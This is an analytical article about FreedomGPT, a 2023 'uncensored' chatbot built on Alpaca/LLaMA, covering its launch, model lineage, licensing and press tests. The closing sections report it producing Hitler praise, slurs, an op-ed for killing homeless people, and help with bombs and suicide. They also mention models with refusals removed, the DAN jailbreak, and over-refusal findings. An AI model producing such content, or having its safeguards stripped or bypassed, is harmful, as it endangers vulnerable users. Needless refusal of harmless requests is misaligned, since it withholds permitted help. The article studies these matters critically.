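# FreedomGPT: the 2023 launch of an "uncensored" chatbot

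## What was launched in March 2023 and what its makers claimed

Age of AI, LLC, a venture firm in Austin, Texas, released the chatbot FreedomGPT in March 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had reached a mass audience a few months earlier. FreedomGPT looked and worked much like ChatGPT, though it ran on Alpaca, a small model from Stanford University. The firm's press release announcing the product, *Now There's an AI GPT Chatbot Without Censorship*, set it apart by promising that it would answer any question.

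Reporters tried FreedomGPT and within days were publishing its offensive and dangerous answers, which made it known outside Austin. The timing also helped, because this minor product from a little-known investor came out during a public argument about how much restraint AI companies should show. Relevant, a Christian magazine, pointed out that the release came one week before a thousand technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in the race to develop AI.

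### How a chatbot comes to withhold an answer

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. It uses the conversation so far to compute a probability for every piece of text, usually a word or part of a word, that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. Age of AI said FreedomGPT's model had seven billion parameters, which is another word for weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it.

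A model trained only on raw text is not yet a chatbot. If asked "What is the capital of Texas?", it may well continue with four more quiz questions, because lists of quiz questions are common on the internet. Developers fix this with instruction tuning, which means training the model further on example requests and answers so that it does what a user asks.

If some of those example answers are polite refusals, the model learns to refuse. This learned refusal is stored in the weights, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. It is a tendency rather than a rule, and it can fail. In *It Was Smart for an AI*, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) tested ChatGPT's assurance that it would not write offensive content and reported that the chatbot kept producing bigoted material.

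An output filter, by contrast, is separate software that checks the model's answer and blocks it if it breaks a rule. The company hosting the chatbot can tighten the filter or switch it off without changing the model. When people run a model on their own computers, the conversation never reaches the company's servers, so a filter there can't block anything. Any refusals the model learned in training remain, because they are stored in its weights.

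Developers use the word "uncensored" in different ways. Age of AI used it for a chatbot with no output filter, which can still refuse requests. That is a smaller promise than other developers make when they use the word for models whose learned refusals someone has deliberately removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a recent case, a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration, which advertises AI that "doesn't say no". At the end of August 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, without many of the usual safeguards. An outside company could alter GLM-5.3 because the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights.

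### The complaint about ChatGPT

In early 2023, chatbots such as ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing and Google's Bard often declined to discuss race, politics or sex, or gave carefully neutral answers. Users disagreed about whether this was sensible or insufferable, and conservatives complained that the caution favored the left. TechBriefly (2023) gave an example then in circulation, in which ChatGPT would not write a tribute to Donald Trump, on the grounds that it might be hurtful or provocative, but would write one to Joe Biden. The site also mentioned research that had found ChatGPT's answers disproportionately progressive, and Republican accusations that OpenAI had built its programmers' politics into the product. A single pair of requests is poor evidence about a system whose answers vary from one attempt to the next, but the example was very easy to repeat and share.

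In December 2022, a Twitter user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for a ChatGPT with the "woke settings" off. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later left it, joined in, calling the danger of training AI to be woke "deadly" and equating being woke with lying. Tangermann described the exchange in *Deranged New AI Has No Guardrails Whatsoever, Proudly Praises Hitler*, an article for the news site Futurism, and wondered whether FreedomGPT was what Musk had in mind.

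The grievance had some basis, and it persists. Schaul (2026) asked several current models political questions designed by researchers for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* The model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in almost all of its answers. Google's Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, used left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

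One response to a perceived slant is to build a chatbot with the opposite slant, as the researcher David Rozado did in early 2023 with RightWingGPT. It echoed conservative talking points and, as Slashdot relayed, cost only about $300 to make. Rozado meant it as a warning about chatbots that people customise to flatter their own politics. Age of AI, by contrast, claimed to leave the slant out altogether.

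It is doubtful that dropping an output filter could achieve that. DQIndia's *FreedomGPT*, a launch report from an Indian technology magazine, illustrated ChatGPT's censorship with a notice that content "may violate our content policy", which looks like the work of a filter. The refusal to praise Trump looks like an ordinary reply from the model, with a reason attached, which suggests that the model had learned to refuse. The complaint about political slant rested mainly on replies of this second kind, which could stay the same even if a company removed all its filters.

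### Who released it, and when

Age of AI's partners came from the software business rather than AI research. John Arrow, the general partner who spoke for FreedomGPT, had co-founded the Austin company Mutual Mobile with four friends from the University of Texas, according to a profile in Founding Austin. At least one other partner, named as Tarun in Age of AI's *General Partners*, also co-founded Mutual Mobile, which found a buyer at the end of 2022. The firm had outside help building FreedomGPT. DQIndia identified CellStrat, an Indian AI lab, as the exclusive partner that developed and hosted FreedomGPT.com for its client. Age of AI's own release did not mention CellStrat.

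The launch is hard to pin to a single date. The earliest firm date is 21 March 2023, when the project's code repository was created on the hosting site GitHub, according to Ecosyste.ms' *FreedomGPT*, an entry in an index of open-source software. The repository holds an application for running the model offline on Mac and Windows computers. It may not have been public that day, since developers often start repositories in private.

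BuzzFeed News published the first press test. GPT-3 Demo's *FreedomGPT*, a directory entry that reproduces BuzzFeed's text, says the chatbot had been public for "just under a week" at that point. TechBriefly retold the story on 31 March, so the website must have been open by about 25 March. The dating in Relevant fits with this. Newspapers began reporting on the pause letter around 29 March, and a week before that is 22 March, the day after the repository appeared.

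Newswire, which distributed Age of AI's press release, lists it under 29 March 2023. The company wrote in it that it was releasing a public beta, or trial version, "today", but people had already been using the site for several days. Age of AI most likely opened the site without an announcement and formally announced it later, which is fairly common among startups.

In its release, Age of AI announced the public beta of a website, FreedomGPT.com, and said that it had also created a version to run locally. The firm added that an open-source version, whose code anyone could inspect and modify, would follow soon. The code must have followed soon after, because SourceForge (2023), a hosting site, registered a copy of the project on 1 April. Later summaries, such as GPT-3 Demo's, often describe FreedomGPT as a program that people ran on their own computers, which overlooks the website.

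### What the company promised

Age of AI dedicated FreedomGPT to "neutrality, privacy, and customization". The claim to neutrality is the weakest of these. The company promised answers without bias, then partly withdrew that promise in the same document by adding that the model derives largely from a subset of the text on the internet and that its answers will reflect this. Neutrality here means only that the company adds nothing of its own. An unfiltered model still has the leanings it acquired in training, and there is no reason to expect those to cancel out.

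The privacy claim is better, at least for the local application. If the model runs on the user's own machine, the questions and answers never have to leave it. Gizmodo Australia later tested the application offline and confirmed that it worked as normal. This is an advantage over ChatGPT, and Age of AI had in mind customers such as hospitals, law firms and other organisations with confidential material, each running its own customised chatbot inside its own network. But in its *FAQs*, the firm called FreedomGPT as a whole "100% private", even though anyone who used the chatbot through the website, which CellStrat hosted, was sending questions to somebody else's server. The firm was more careful in the launch release, where it used the phrase only for the local version.

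The firm also claimed a safety benefit, but its reasoning was thin. Arrow said in the release that FreedomGPT would advance AI safety "through transparency". Age of AI answered the question of whether the chatbot was dangerous by saying that censorship cannot make AI safe, that trying to do so is like censoring free speech in the name of safety, and that AI merely reflects what went into it. In *What is FreedomGPT?*, Dicki (2023) quotes the project's goal as showing that "AI Safety isn't advanced through censorship".

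The firm has a point that people who see only filtered answers may get a false idea of what a model can produce, and that researchers learn more from a system they can examine. But it never explained how transparency would protect someone who receives a dangerous answer. The comparison with free speech is also weak, because free speech laws protect people from being silenced, while an output filter limits what a company's own product gives its customers. A person can dislike such filters without thinking that they violate anyone's right to speak.

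The fullest definition of "uncensored" comes from a later press release by FreedomGPT, LLC, the subsidiary that took over the product. It says that users always see the exact answer the model produced and that nobody filters it "after the fact". The 2023 launch release contains the same phrase, so the meaning seems to have been stable. The later release also promised that the model would answer literally anything, 100% of the time, which does not follow from the definition. Age of AI had already acknowledged as much in its FAQ, which described the model's "natural tendency" to avoid saying certain things, a friendlier term for learned refusal.

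### Arrow's case for a chatbot without guardrails

Arrow explained the philosophy in an interview with BuzzFeed News, the original source of the remarks that several outlets repeated. Arrow argued that using a language model should be like consulting "your own brain or a close friend", and that if a chatbot refuses some questions or, worse, judges the person asking, people will hold back or stop using it.

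This has some force as an argument about privacy. People do ask search engines questions they would be embarrassed to ask aloud, and a scolding reply might well put them off. It is less convincing as an argument against refusal, because close friends often refuse things, and a friend who would help with anything would be worrying. Arrow's other comparison, reported by Relevant, is to a pen, and it suits the conclusion better. Nobody expects a pen to censor the writer, and hardly anyone would want one that did. In this comparison the chatbot is only a tool, and the person using it is responsible. The obvious objection is that a language model, unlike a pen, may supply something the writer did not know.

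Arrow accepted guardrails for a model made for children or for work, as Tangermann noted, but he thought it essential that people also have access to some AI without any. This position is more moderate than the publicity suggested. It lets whoever offers a chatbot for a particular purpose choose its restrictions, and objects only to every available chatbot having them.

He made an even narrower promise to BuzzFeed, that Age of AI would not "inject bias or censorship" once the chatbot had determined what it was going to say, however woke or unwoke the answer. The company could keep this promise, unlike the one to answer any question, because it only had to refrain from installing a filter. The promise did not commit the company to anything about what the model itself would generate.

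Age of AI also had a business reason for launching FreedomGPT, which it stated openly. In its FAQ, the firm said a central investing thesis was that every person and organisation will need a private language model, and that it looked to invest in companies that would bring this about. FreedomGPT was a demonstration of the thesis as well as a product, and the firm invited investors and founders who shared its outlook to get in touch. Although it promoted FreedomGPT as uncensored, Age of AI later listed it in its portfolio alongside Anthropic, an AI safety company, and praised Anthropic's chatbot Claude for being easy to steer.

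## What the code and Stanford's documents show

Age of AI promised to add nothing to the output of FreedomGPT's model, which other people had built. Meta trained the LLaMA model, a group at Stanford turned it into Alpaca, and hobbyists copied Alpaca and shrank it enough to run on a laptop. Most of these people published what they did, so the model's origins are easier to trace than FreedomGPT's launch date.

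### From LLaMA to Alpaca

Meta announced the LLaMA family of language models in February 2023. FreedomGPT's model descends from the smallest, called 7B, which has 6.7 billion weights. According to *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained 7B on a trillion words and word fragments, mostly from web pages, with some books, Wikipedia articles and computer code.

Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a noncommercial licence, but they leaked almost at once. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate*, pointed out that anyone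 could now download LLaMA, alter it and deploy it however they liked.

Raw LLaMA was a poor chatbot. That same month a software engineer, Alfredo Ortega, connected the leaked weights to the chat service Discord and called the result BasedGPT. Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* reports that when asked who won the Second World War, BasedGPT answered with the number 40,579,371, followed by more questions about the war. It would also rank ethnicities from worst to best, and one user was already praising it as "an uncensored model".

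In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford cheaply trained LLaMA 7B to follow instructions. They started with 175 human-written examples, each pairing an instruction with a suitable answer. They showed some of these to text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model, and had it write new instructions in the same style, with answers. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500 in fees. Instruction tuning LLaMA 7B on these examples took three hours on eight A100s, which are powerful Nvidia data-centre chips, and cost less than $100.

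To see how well this had worked, five students who had built Alpaca compared its answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. That is a remarkable result for under $600, but a narrow one, because the students were judging their own model and the tasks were things like writing emails and social media posts. They acknowledged that the test was limited, and that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than text-davinci-003. Their example was an answer that gave Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, though Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

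### A chat window around a downloaded model

FreedomGPT's code was on GitHub under the account name ohmplatform. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saved the project's front page twice in April 2023. In the later copy, from 14 April, *Freedom GPT* (ohmplatform, 2023) describes "a desktop application that allows users to run alpaca models on their local machine". The developers built the chat window with Electron and React, two common tools for making desktop programs out of web pages. The window sent its requests to an address on the user's computer, where a free program called alpaca.cpp ran the model.

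alpaca.cpp could already hold a conversation by itself. kmizu, in *Alpaca.cpp*, a copy of that project, preserves the instructions, which amount to downloading a file and typing a few commands. FreedomGPT therefore gave people who were comfortable with a command line very little that they didn't have. It mattered more to everyone else, since most people will never compile a program in order to talk to a chatbot.

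The model was also a ready-made file. In the credits, ohmplatform linked to a compressed version of Alpaca on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. A user called Sosaka uploaded that file on 21 March 2023, the same day that FreedomGPT's repository appeared on GitHub. According to the accompanying note, *Alpaca-native-4bit-ggml* (Sosaka, 2023), Sosaka had converted it from a model by another user, chavinlo.

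chavinlo's model was a replica of Alpaca. According to its description, *Stanford Alpaca*, chavinlo trained LLaMA 7B on Stanford's instructions using four A100s for six hours, with computing time donated by a company. That comes to 24 chip-hours, exactly what Stanford had used. Stanford's own weights were not yet public. Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-7b-wdiff* (2023) shows the group first posting them on 13 April, as a list of differences from LLaMA's weights that was useless to anyone who did not have LLaMA. FreedomGPT, then, almost certainly launched with somebody's reproduction of Alpaca and not with the model that Stanford had tested.

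Which reproduction the app used at launch is less certain. The copy of the front page from 11 April, also by ohmplatform, has no credits and describes the app as "based on Alpaca Lora". That is a different reproduction, made with LoRA, a shortcut that trains a small set of additional weights instead of adjusting all the model's weights. chavinlo stated in capital letters that the linked model had not used LoRA. The developers may have switched files or mixed up the names. Both reproductions were LLaMA trained on Stanford's examples, so the difference matters little here.

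The credits give some reason to suspect a mix-up. They describe LLaMA as an "approximate nearest neighbor search algorithm", which is a method for finding similar items in a large collection and is unrelated to chatbots. They also describe Alpaca Lora as software for LoRa radios, a long-range wireless technology that shares the name. These entries read like a language model's guesses, though there is no proof. The description of LLaMA was still on the page when Ecosyste.ms copied it in 2025.

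There is no evidence that Age of AI trained any part of the model itself. The repository's description refers to "the FreedomGPT LLM", which suggests the firm had its own model, but the instructions on the front page include no training step and the credits attribute the model to others. This evidence covers only the desktop application. CellStrat, which hosted the website, may have run a slightly different model there, although the seven billion parameters that Age of AI advertised match LLaMA 7B.

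### Why it fits on a laptop

A computer needs to hold all of a model's weights in memory to run it at a reasonable speed. Developers commonly store each weight as a 16-bit number, and there are eight bits in a byte, so a model with seven billion weights needs:

7 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 14 billion bytes, or 14 gigabytes (GB)

That is too much for a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The solution is quantization, which means rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. Four bits are enough to distinguish 16 values, and at four bits per weight the same model needs:

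7 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 = 3.5 billion bytes, or 3.5 GB

The file that Sosaka uploaded is somewhat larger, at 4.21 GB, or about five bits for each of the 6.7 billion weights. The extra bit goes mostly to scaling factors, which the software stores for each small block of weights to turn the rounded values back into usable numbers. According to Sosaka's note, the model needs 5 GB of memory and runs on an ordinary processor, without a graphics card.

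Rounding makes a model somewhat less accurate. Stanford did not mention compressing Alpaca before comparing it with text-davinci-003, so the 90 to 89 result probably comes from the full-size model and is weak evidence about the compressed version that FreedomGPT's users ran.

All of this was very new. alpaca.cpp was a modification of llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov's program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. Willison's *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* records developments from a few days in mid-March. Someone ran the model on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per word fragment. Someone else ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per fragment, and a day later an older Pixel produced one per second. FreedomGPT's repository appeared the following week.

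### No safeguard to remove

Nobody in the chain from Meta to Age of AI is on record as removing a safeguard, and there were hardly any to remove. The documents therefore do not support describing FreedomGPT as a version of ChatGPT with the safety features removed.

Meta had released LLaMA as a text predictor, without training it to refuse dangerous requests. The Stanford group then trained it only to be helpful. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had "not designed adequate safety measures" and that Alpaca was therefore not ready for general use. Their project page, preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Stanford Alpaca*, warns that the group had not yet trained the model "to be safe and harmless" and asks users to be cautious.

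Stanford put two safeguards on its public demo of Alpaca. A filter checked the model's answers with OpenAI's content moderation service, and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text, let others detect with some probability that Alpaca had written it. Both were part of the demo, not the model's weights. The researchers wrote that people could get around these measures by training their own models, but they published the training recipe because they judged that the benefits for research outweighed the risks.

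Stanford closed the Alpaca demo on 21 March, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The group cited the cost of hosting and inadequate content filters. FreedomGPT's repository appeared the same day, probably by coincidence.

As far as these documents show, Age of AI accurately described the desktop app as "uncensored", in the sense that it had no output filter. Replicas of Alpaca came without Stanford's filter, and the firm did not add one.

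This does not excuse the firm, which offered the general public a model whose designers had said it was unfit for general use. Making the model safer would also have taken little extra training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) took 20,000 of the Alpaca examples and added varying numbers of examples showing safe answers, most of them refusals. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make LLaMA 7B much less harmful, with no clear loss of quality elsewhere. With 2,000, the model was overly cautious on more than half of a set of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as where to "shoot a photo". This gives some support to Arrow's complaint about preachy chatbots, but the experiment also shows that there was a lot of room between no safety training and too much. The paper came out six months after FreedomGPT, so Age of AI could not have used its method.

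Age of AI had acknowledged that its model had learned to refuse some requests. If nobody trained Alpaca to be safe, this behavior most likely came from text-davinci-003, though that is an inference Stanford did not test. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-003 to follow instructions, and it probably declined or softened its answers to some improper ones. Any such answers among Stanford's 52,000 examples would have taught Alpaca to do the same. Bianchi and colleagues similarly observed that models trained on people's saved conversations with ChatGPT inherited some of its guardrails.

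The effect was weak in Alpaca. Bianchi and colleagues read 50 answers that a LLaMA 7B model trained only on Alpaca data gave to malicious instructions, and judged 44 unsafe. Their model is closely related to FreedomGPT's but not identical, because they used a cleaned-up sample of the data.

The model's answers also depended heavily on how people phrased a request. It would say no when asked whether it thought violence against women was a migrants' issue, but it was much more likely to comply when told to write a reason why it was. A tester could therefore get either a decent or an appalling answer from such a chatbot on the same subject, and neither would show what the model "really" believed.

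### Stanford's ban on commercial use

Stanford prohibited commercial use of Alpaca for three reasons. Alpaca was made from LLaMA and inherited its noncommercial licence restriction. OpenAI's terms prohibited using text-davinci-003's output to develop models that competed with OpenAI. Alpaca also lacked adequate safety measures.

FreedomGPT fits these conditions very poorly. A venture firm offered the model to the public as an alternative to OpenAI's main product, partly to promote its own investment thesis. The desktop app was free, but Stanford's project page said that people should not use models trained on its data outside research, even noncommercially. Age of AI's developers had good reason to know this, because the front page of alpaca.cpp, in kmizu's copy, carries a disclaimer that the weights are for research only and explains why.

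The legal position is less clear than the ethical one. Age of AI seems to have obtained the weights from strangers' uploads, and there is no sign that it ever accepted Meta's licence or generated training data with OpenAI's model. Lawyers would have to settle whether such terms bind someone who never agreed to them, but Stanford's wishes are clear.

Age of AI was still free to share the app's own code. Ecosyste.ms lists it under GPL-3.0, a licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell software if they pass on the same freedoms. That licence covers the chat window but not the model inside it. Stanford also licensed its code separately, with a permissive licence for the training code and a noncommercial one for the data and weights. FreedomGPT's credits included thanks to everyone involved for releasing their work under "open source licenses", but the weights were not released under one.

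Meta tried to contain LLaMA. Vice reported that GitHub had received a takedown request over one user's copy, and Meta said it investigated suspected violations of the research licence. In a June letter published by the U.S. Senate (2023), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta for any takedown notices or cease-and-desist letters it had sent. They discussed Alpaca but did not mention FreedomGPT. None of these sources records Meta, Stanford or OpenAI acting against FreedomGPT, though a private letter might leave no public trace. Sosaka's file was still on Hugging Face more than a year after the upload.

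### What FreedomGPT became

Lesfite's later copy of the code, *Freedom GPT*, shows that the developers soon replaced alpaca.cpp with llama.cpp. When Gizmodo Australia tried the desktop app, users could choose between Alpaca and LLaMA and switch between them during a conversation. The reviewer noticed little difference, though Alpaca was often more conversational. The app was bad at keeping track of earlier messages, and closing it permanently erased them.

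FreedomGPT then announced a browser version that worked on phones, an "app store" for AI models and its own model, Liberty, which it described as the world's most capable uncensored model. It did not say in the announcement how it had made Liberty or what the model was based on. The company also claimed that two million people had visited its website. Nobody outside the company appears to have checked that figure, and it counts visitors rather than regular users.

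In August 2024 the company introduced a "Panel of Experts", which sent a user's request to several leading models, including Google's and OpenAI's, and combined their output. *FreedomGPT forces AI rivals to collaborate* (Harris, 2024) reported the announcement, in which Arrow said, "Sometimes the best partnerships are involuntary." The change was odd because the product had started as a way to avoid such companies.

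The same announcement included a way to use FreedomGPT's models for free. While a user's computer was idle, the desktop app would answer other users' requests or mine cryptocurrency, and the user would earn tokens to spend on FreedomGPT. The company estimated that a user would typically earn about $5 in credit a day. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the instructions, users could enable mining, which used a program called XMRig. The arrangement fits awkwardly with the original promise of privacy, because a request answered on another user's computer has to leave the computer of the person who wrote it.

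By July 2025 the service was advertising more than 50 models. *Network Traffic Analysis of Freedom GPT*, by Keysight, which makes network-testing equipment, lists Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Liberty among them. Keysight recorded the traffic from a session of about ten minutes on the website. With model selection on automatic, the answer came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. A user looking for a chatbot without guardrails could therefore get a mainstream company's model, with any refusals it had learned in training.

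The last recorded update to FreedomGPT's public code was in June 2024. By 2026, SourcePulse, a directory of software projects, rated the repository inactive. It had 2,675 stars, which are roughly GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. The web service does not depend on that repository, and it is unclear whether the service was still running in late 2026.

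## What journalists found when they tested it

Pranav Dixit of BuzzFeed News tested FreedomGPT in late March 2023, less than a week after it went public. Most later accounts of the chatbot's behavior trace back to his article. Dixit probably used the website rather than the desktop app, because Arrow was still telling the press that the open-source release was planned. Futurism, TechBriefly and Relevant soon retold the findings, generally giving FreedomGPT's answers without the exact prompts, which makes some of the answers hard to interpret.

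### The answers that made news

Tangermann reported that in Dixit's test, FreedomGPT praised Hitler, called the 2020 US presidential election rigged and used the n-word. It also wrote an opinion piece in favor of shooting homeless people to end San Francisco's homelessness crisis. Relevant reported that the chatbot had offered help with suicide, making a bomb, cleaning up a crime scene and finding videos of child sexual abuse.

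The opinion piece was a writing task, so it was expected to argue for a position. It is less clear from the retellings what Dixit asked for about the election. TechBriefly described a text that tried to persuade readers of the conspiracy theory, which sounds like another writing task. But if Dixit asked whether the election was fair, then FreedomGPT misinformed someone who wanted to know, which would be a worse failure. It is also unclear how FreedomGPT used the slur, since a chatbot can print the word as an insult or while explaining what it means. Tangermann wrote that FreedomGPT "threw around" the word, which suggests an insult, but he quoted no sentence containing it.

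It is unclear whether the dangerous advice was correct, and none of the retellings mentions anyone checking. Reporters had good reasons not to, since testing bomb instructions would be dangerous and visiting the sites FreedomGPT listed could be a crime. Stanford researchers had already noticed that Alpaca made things up, so some or all of those "popular websites" may not have existed. Dixit's test therefore shows only that FreedomGPT would write text that looked like dangerous instructions.

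Wrong instructions can still do harm. A faulty bomb recipe may injure the person who follows it, and an answer that treats suicide as a practical problem could hurt a suicidal reader whether or not it is accurate. But without checking the answers' accuracy, no one can confidently claim that FreedomGPT gave people a real new capability.

### The answers that headlines left out

FreedomGPT's first answers were ordinary. According to TechBriefly, when the chatbot was asked whether transgender people were worse than cisgender people, it answered no and added that transgender people faced more difficulties and a greater risk of prejudice.

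Another prompt proposed leaving San Francisco's homeless population to drown in the ocean as a solution to the homelessness crisis. Tech Newsday's *Age of AI launches new language model dubbed FreedomGPT* (2023), which drew on an article in MarkTechPost, reports that the chatbot rejected the idea, answering that drowning people violates their human rights and would be an act of violence, not a solution. Yet FreedomGPT wrote an opinion piece in favor of killing homeless people by another method. The form of the request probably mattered more than the method.

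FreedomGPT also said yes when asked whether Hitler was a horrible person, and referred to the atrocities of his rule.

Tangermann and Relevant mentioned none of these answers. TechBriefly did, but it first said that the program gladly complied with every request, which its own examples contradict. Other writers made the opposite mistake. *FreedomGPT*, a 2023 article by K.C. Sabreena Basheer for the data science site Analytics Vidhya, called the chatbot "ethically balanced" and said that its developers had programmed it to put ethical considerations first. There is no sign that Stanford or Age of AI did any such programming.

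A simpler explanation is that Alpaca learned from a vast amount of human writing and from examples generated by an OpenAI model. Few of those texts would have recommended drowning homeless people, and most that discussed whether Hitler was bad would have said that he was. A model can repeat common moral opinions without a built-in safeguard, and may still write the opposite when a user asks.

### Two answers about Hitler

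FreedomGPT's answers about Hitler look contradictory only if both are statements of what it believed. The model would have produced each one by predicting text piece by piece.

An answer to the question of whether Hitler was a horrible person is very likely to start with "yes." That makes an explanation likely to follow, and the most likely explanations mention the Holocaust and the war.

If the user asks for praise of Hitler, the model's instruction tuning makes praise the most likely continuation. Once the first sentence is flattering, a second flattering sentence becomes more likely too. Only the prompt has changed from the previous case, not the model's weights.

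FreedomGPT produced a text endorsing Hitler, but it is misleading to say that FreedomGPT endorsed him. That would imply a stable view, which would have to show up however the user put the question. The model's one "yes" when asked whether Hitler was a horrible person is also weak evidence that it would condemn him in every conversation, because the question already suggests the reply.

To find out whether FreedomGPT had a stable view of Hitler, a tester would have to ask about him in many wordings, including questions slanted in opposite directions, and repeat each one. Brookings, a Washington think tank, ran a similar test on ChatGPT, submitting political statements along with their opposites, and found that it sometimes answered the same question differently at different times. None of the accounts of FreedomGPT describes a comparable test.

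The law professor Nate Persily made a related point about Grok in the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025), saying it is less interesting if users can trick a chatbot into saying terrible things. Users didn't have to trick FreedomGPT, but if they asked for praise of Hitler and got it, they also learned little about what the chatbot would say unprompted.

When the chatbot complies, the user learns that nothing blocked the request. For some harms, that is the finding that matters. A person who wants propaganda to post online doesn't care whether the model has opinions, and neither do the people who will read it. The difference between complying and endorsing matters even less for dangerous advice, such as advice about bombs, because people aren't worried about whether the chatbot approves of it. The difference matters most for the charge that FreedomGPT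 was a Nazi or racist chatbot, which the published answers do not support.

### How often it would comply

One answer is enough to show that a chatbot can produce something, but not that it usually does. Suppose that FreedomGPT complied with a certain request only one time in five, and that a tester was willing to try ten times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one bad answer is:

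1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The tester would succeed in about nine cases out of ten, and an article that printed the result would read exactly like one about a chatbot that complied every time. There is no reason to think Dixit worked this way. Relevant wrote that the answers took "only a little prompting", which suggests few failed attempts. But the retellings give no count of prompts or refusals, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them.

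Measuring how often FreedomGPT gave unsafe answers would require a list of requests drawn up in advance and a count of all the answers, including the unremarkable ones. The closest substitute is a test by Bianchi and colleagues, in which a closely related model gave unsafe answers to most malicious instructions. FreedomGPT would probably have done the same, so Dixit's examples are unlikely to have been flukes.

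The evidence for the comparison with ChatGPT is also weaker than it seems. Basheer wrote that mainstream models would never answer the questions FreedomGPT answered, and the other articles make much the same claim, but none of the articles reports sending the same prompts to both chatbots. Gaumond and Wittes got ChatGPT to produce bigoted text without much difficulty in the same period. FreedomGPT was very probably more compliant, especially on bombs and suicide, but these articles can't show by how much.

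Half a dozen articles about FreedomGPT's answers may reflect only one or two tests. Tech Newsday took its examples from MarkTechPost, Tangermann's came from BuzzFeed News, and most of the other articles' examples overlap with those from one of those two sources.

### Using it for ordinary things

Later reviewers were more interested in how good FreedomGPT was. Gizmodo's *How to Use FreedomGPT to Install Free ChatGPT Alternatives Locally*, which Gizmodo Australia also carried, tested the desktop app but avoided ethically or legally dubious prompts. It suggested using the app to explain difficult concepts, weigh decisions, outline research and write poetry.

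Gizmodo found the interface basic. The app put all of a user's chats into one long conversation, and users who switched models partway through could not see afterwards which model had written which answer. The reviewer recommended the app for standalone questions because its memory was poor.

Gizmodo's review sometimes claims more than it tested. It stated that FreedomGPT would readily discuss subjects such as illegal activities, but Gizmodo had chosen not to ask about them. It also noted that the website by then used a different set of models and charged for them. The results are good evidence about the app, but they can't confirm or undermine the responses Dixit got from FreedomGPT at launch.

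In June 2023, Leonard Sengere tried the app for the Zimbabwean technology site Techzim, in an article called *Freedom GPT*. Sengere preferred Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, but thought FreedomGPT was worth having for people without reliable internet. The download was about 4 GB, and the makers recommended a computer with at least 8 GB of memory. One reader objected that anybody who could afford all that probably didn't need an offline chatbot. Sengere agreed, but said it might still help people who travel or have bad reception, especially during long power cuts.

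Another reader, Trevor, measured the app's memory use at about 4.5 GB and then asked FreedomGPT how much memory it required. It replied with generic advice about running a modern operating system. This is an anecdote from a comment section, but it illustrates that the chatbot could answer a question without giving much useful information, a limitation that the argument about censorship tended to obscure.

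Age of AI had advertised a better chatbot than the two reviews describe. In its launch release, the firm promised "near-instantaneous responses" from the local version and extraordinary ability for a model of its size. Gizmodo's reviewer had to choose between a slower, full version of each model and a faster, less complete one.

### The company's reply

Arrow treated the coverage as a success, telling BuzzFeed News that FreedomGPT had "done a great job infuriating both sides of the woke movement". He offered no evidence about who was infuriated, though the ordinary answer about transgender people might have annoyed some users who had hoped for an anti-woke chatbot, and the slur might have angered almost everybody else. Infuriating both sides is also a bad test of neutrality, because a chatbot that insulted its users at random would do the same. To show neutrality, Age of AI would have had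 to send FreedomGPT matching requests from the left and the right, such as requests for tributes to Trump and to Biden, and compare the results. There is no record that the company made such a comparison.

He also said, according to Relevant, that the chatbot was not meant to be an arbiter of truth. That position is reasonable for a tool that drafts text but harder to accept for one the firm advertised as answering any question, because people who ask questions usually want true answers.

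Age of AI replied at more length in its FAQ, which is undated but mentions articles and Twitter posts about offensive answers. It claimed that most of the questionable answers came from people trying to push the boundaries or get around the model's "natural tendency" to avoid saying such things. It also said that posting an offensive answer in public reflects on the person who shares it, not on the language model.

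The first claim is partly right. The answers about drowning and transgender people do show a tendency towards decent replies, and some testers were certainly looking for the boundaries. But "circumvent" suggests an obstacle that took some ingenuity to get past. ChatGPT users often faced one, and TechBriefly referred its readers to the DAN prompt, a script that tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The accounts of Dixit's test include nothing similar, and as far as they show, asking directly for the offensive thing was enough.

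This defense also fits badly with the product's name and advertising, though it is consistent with "uncensored" in the firm's narrow sense. Age of AI had promised a chatbot that would answer any question, then explained the worst answers by saying that users had overcome its tendency to refuse. A strong tendency to refuse would have made the promise false, while one as weak as Dixit's results suggest does little to shift responsibility onto users.

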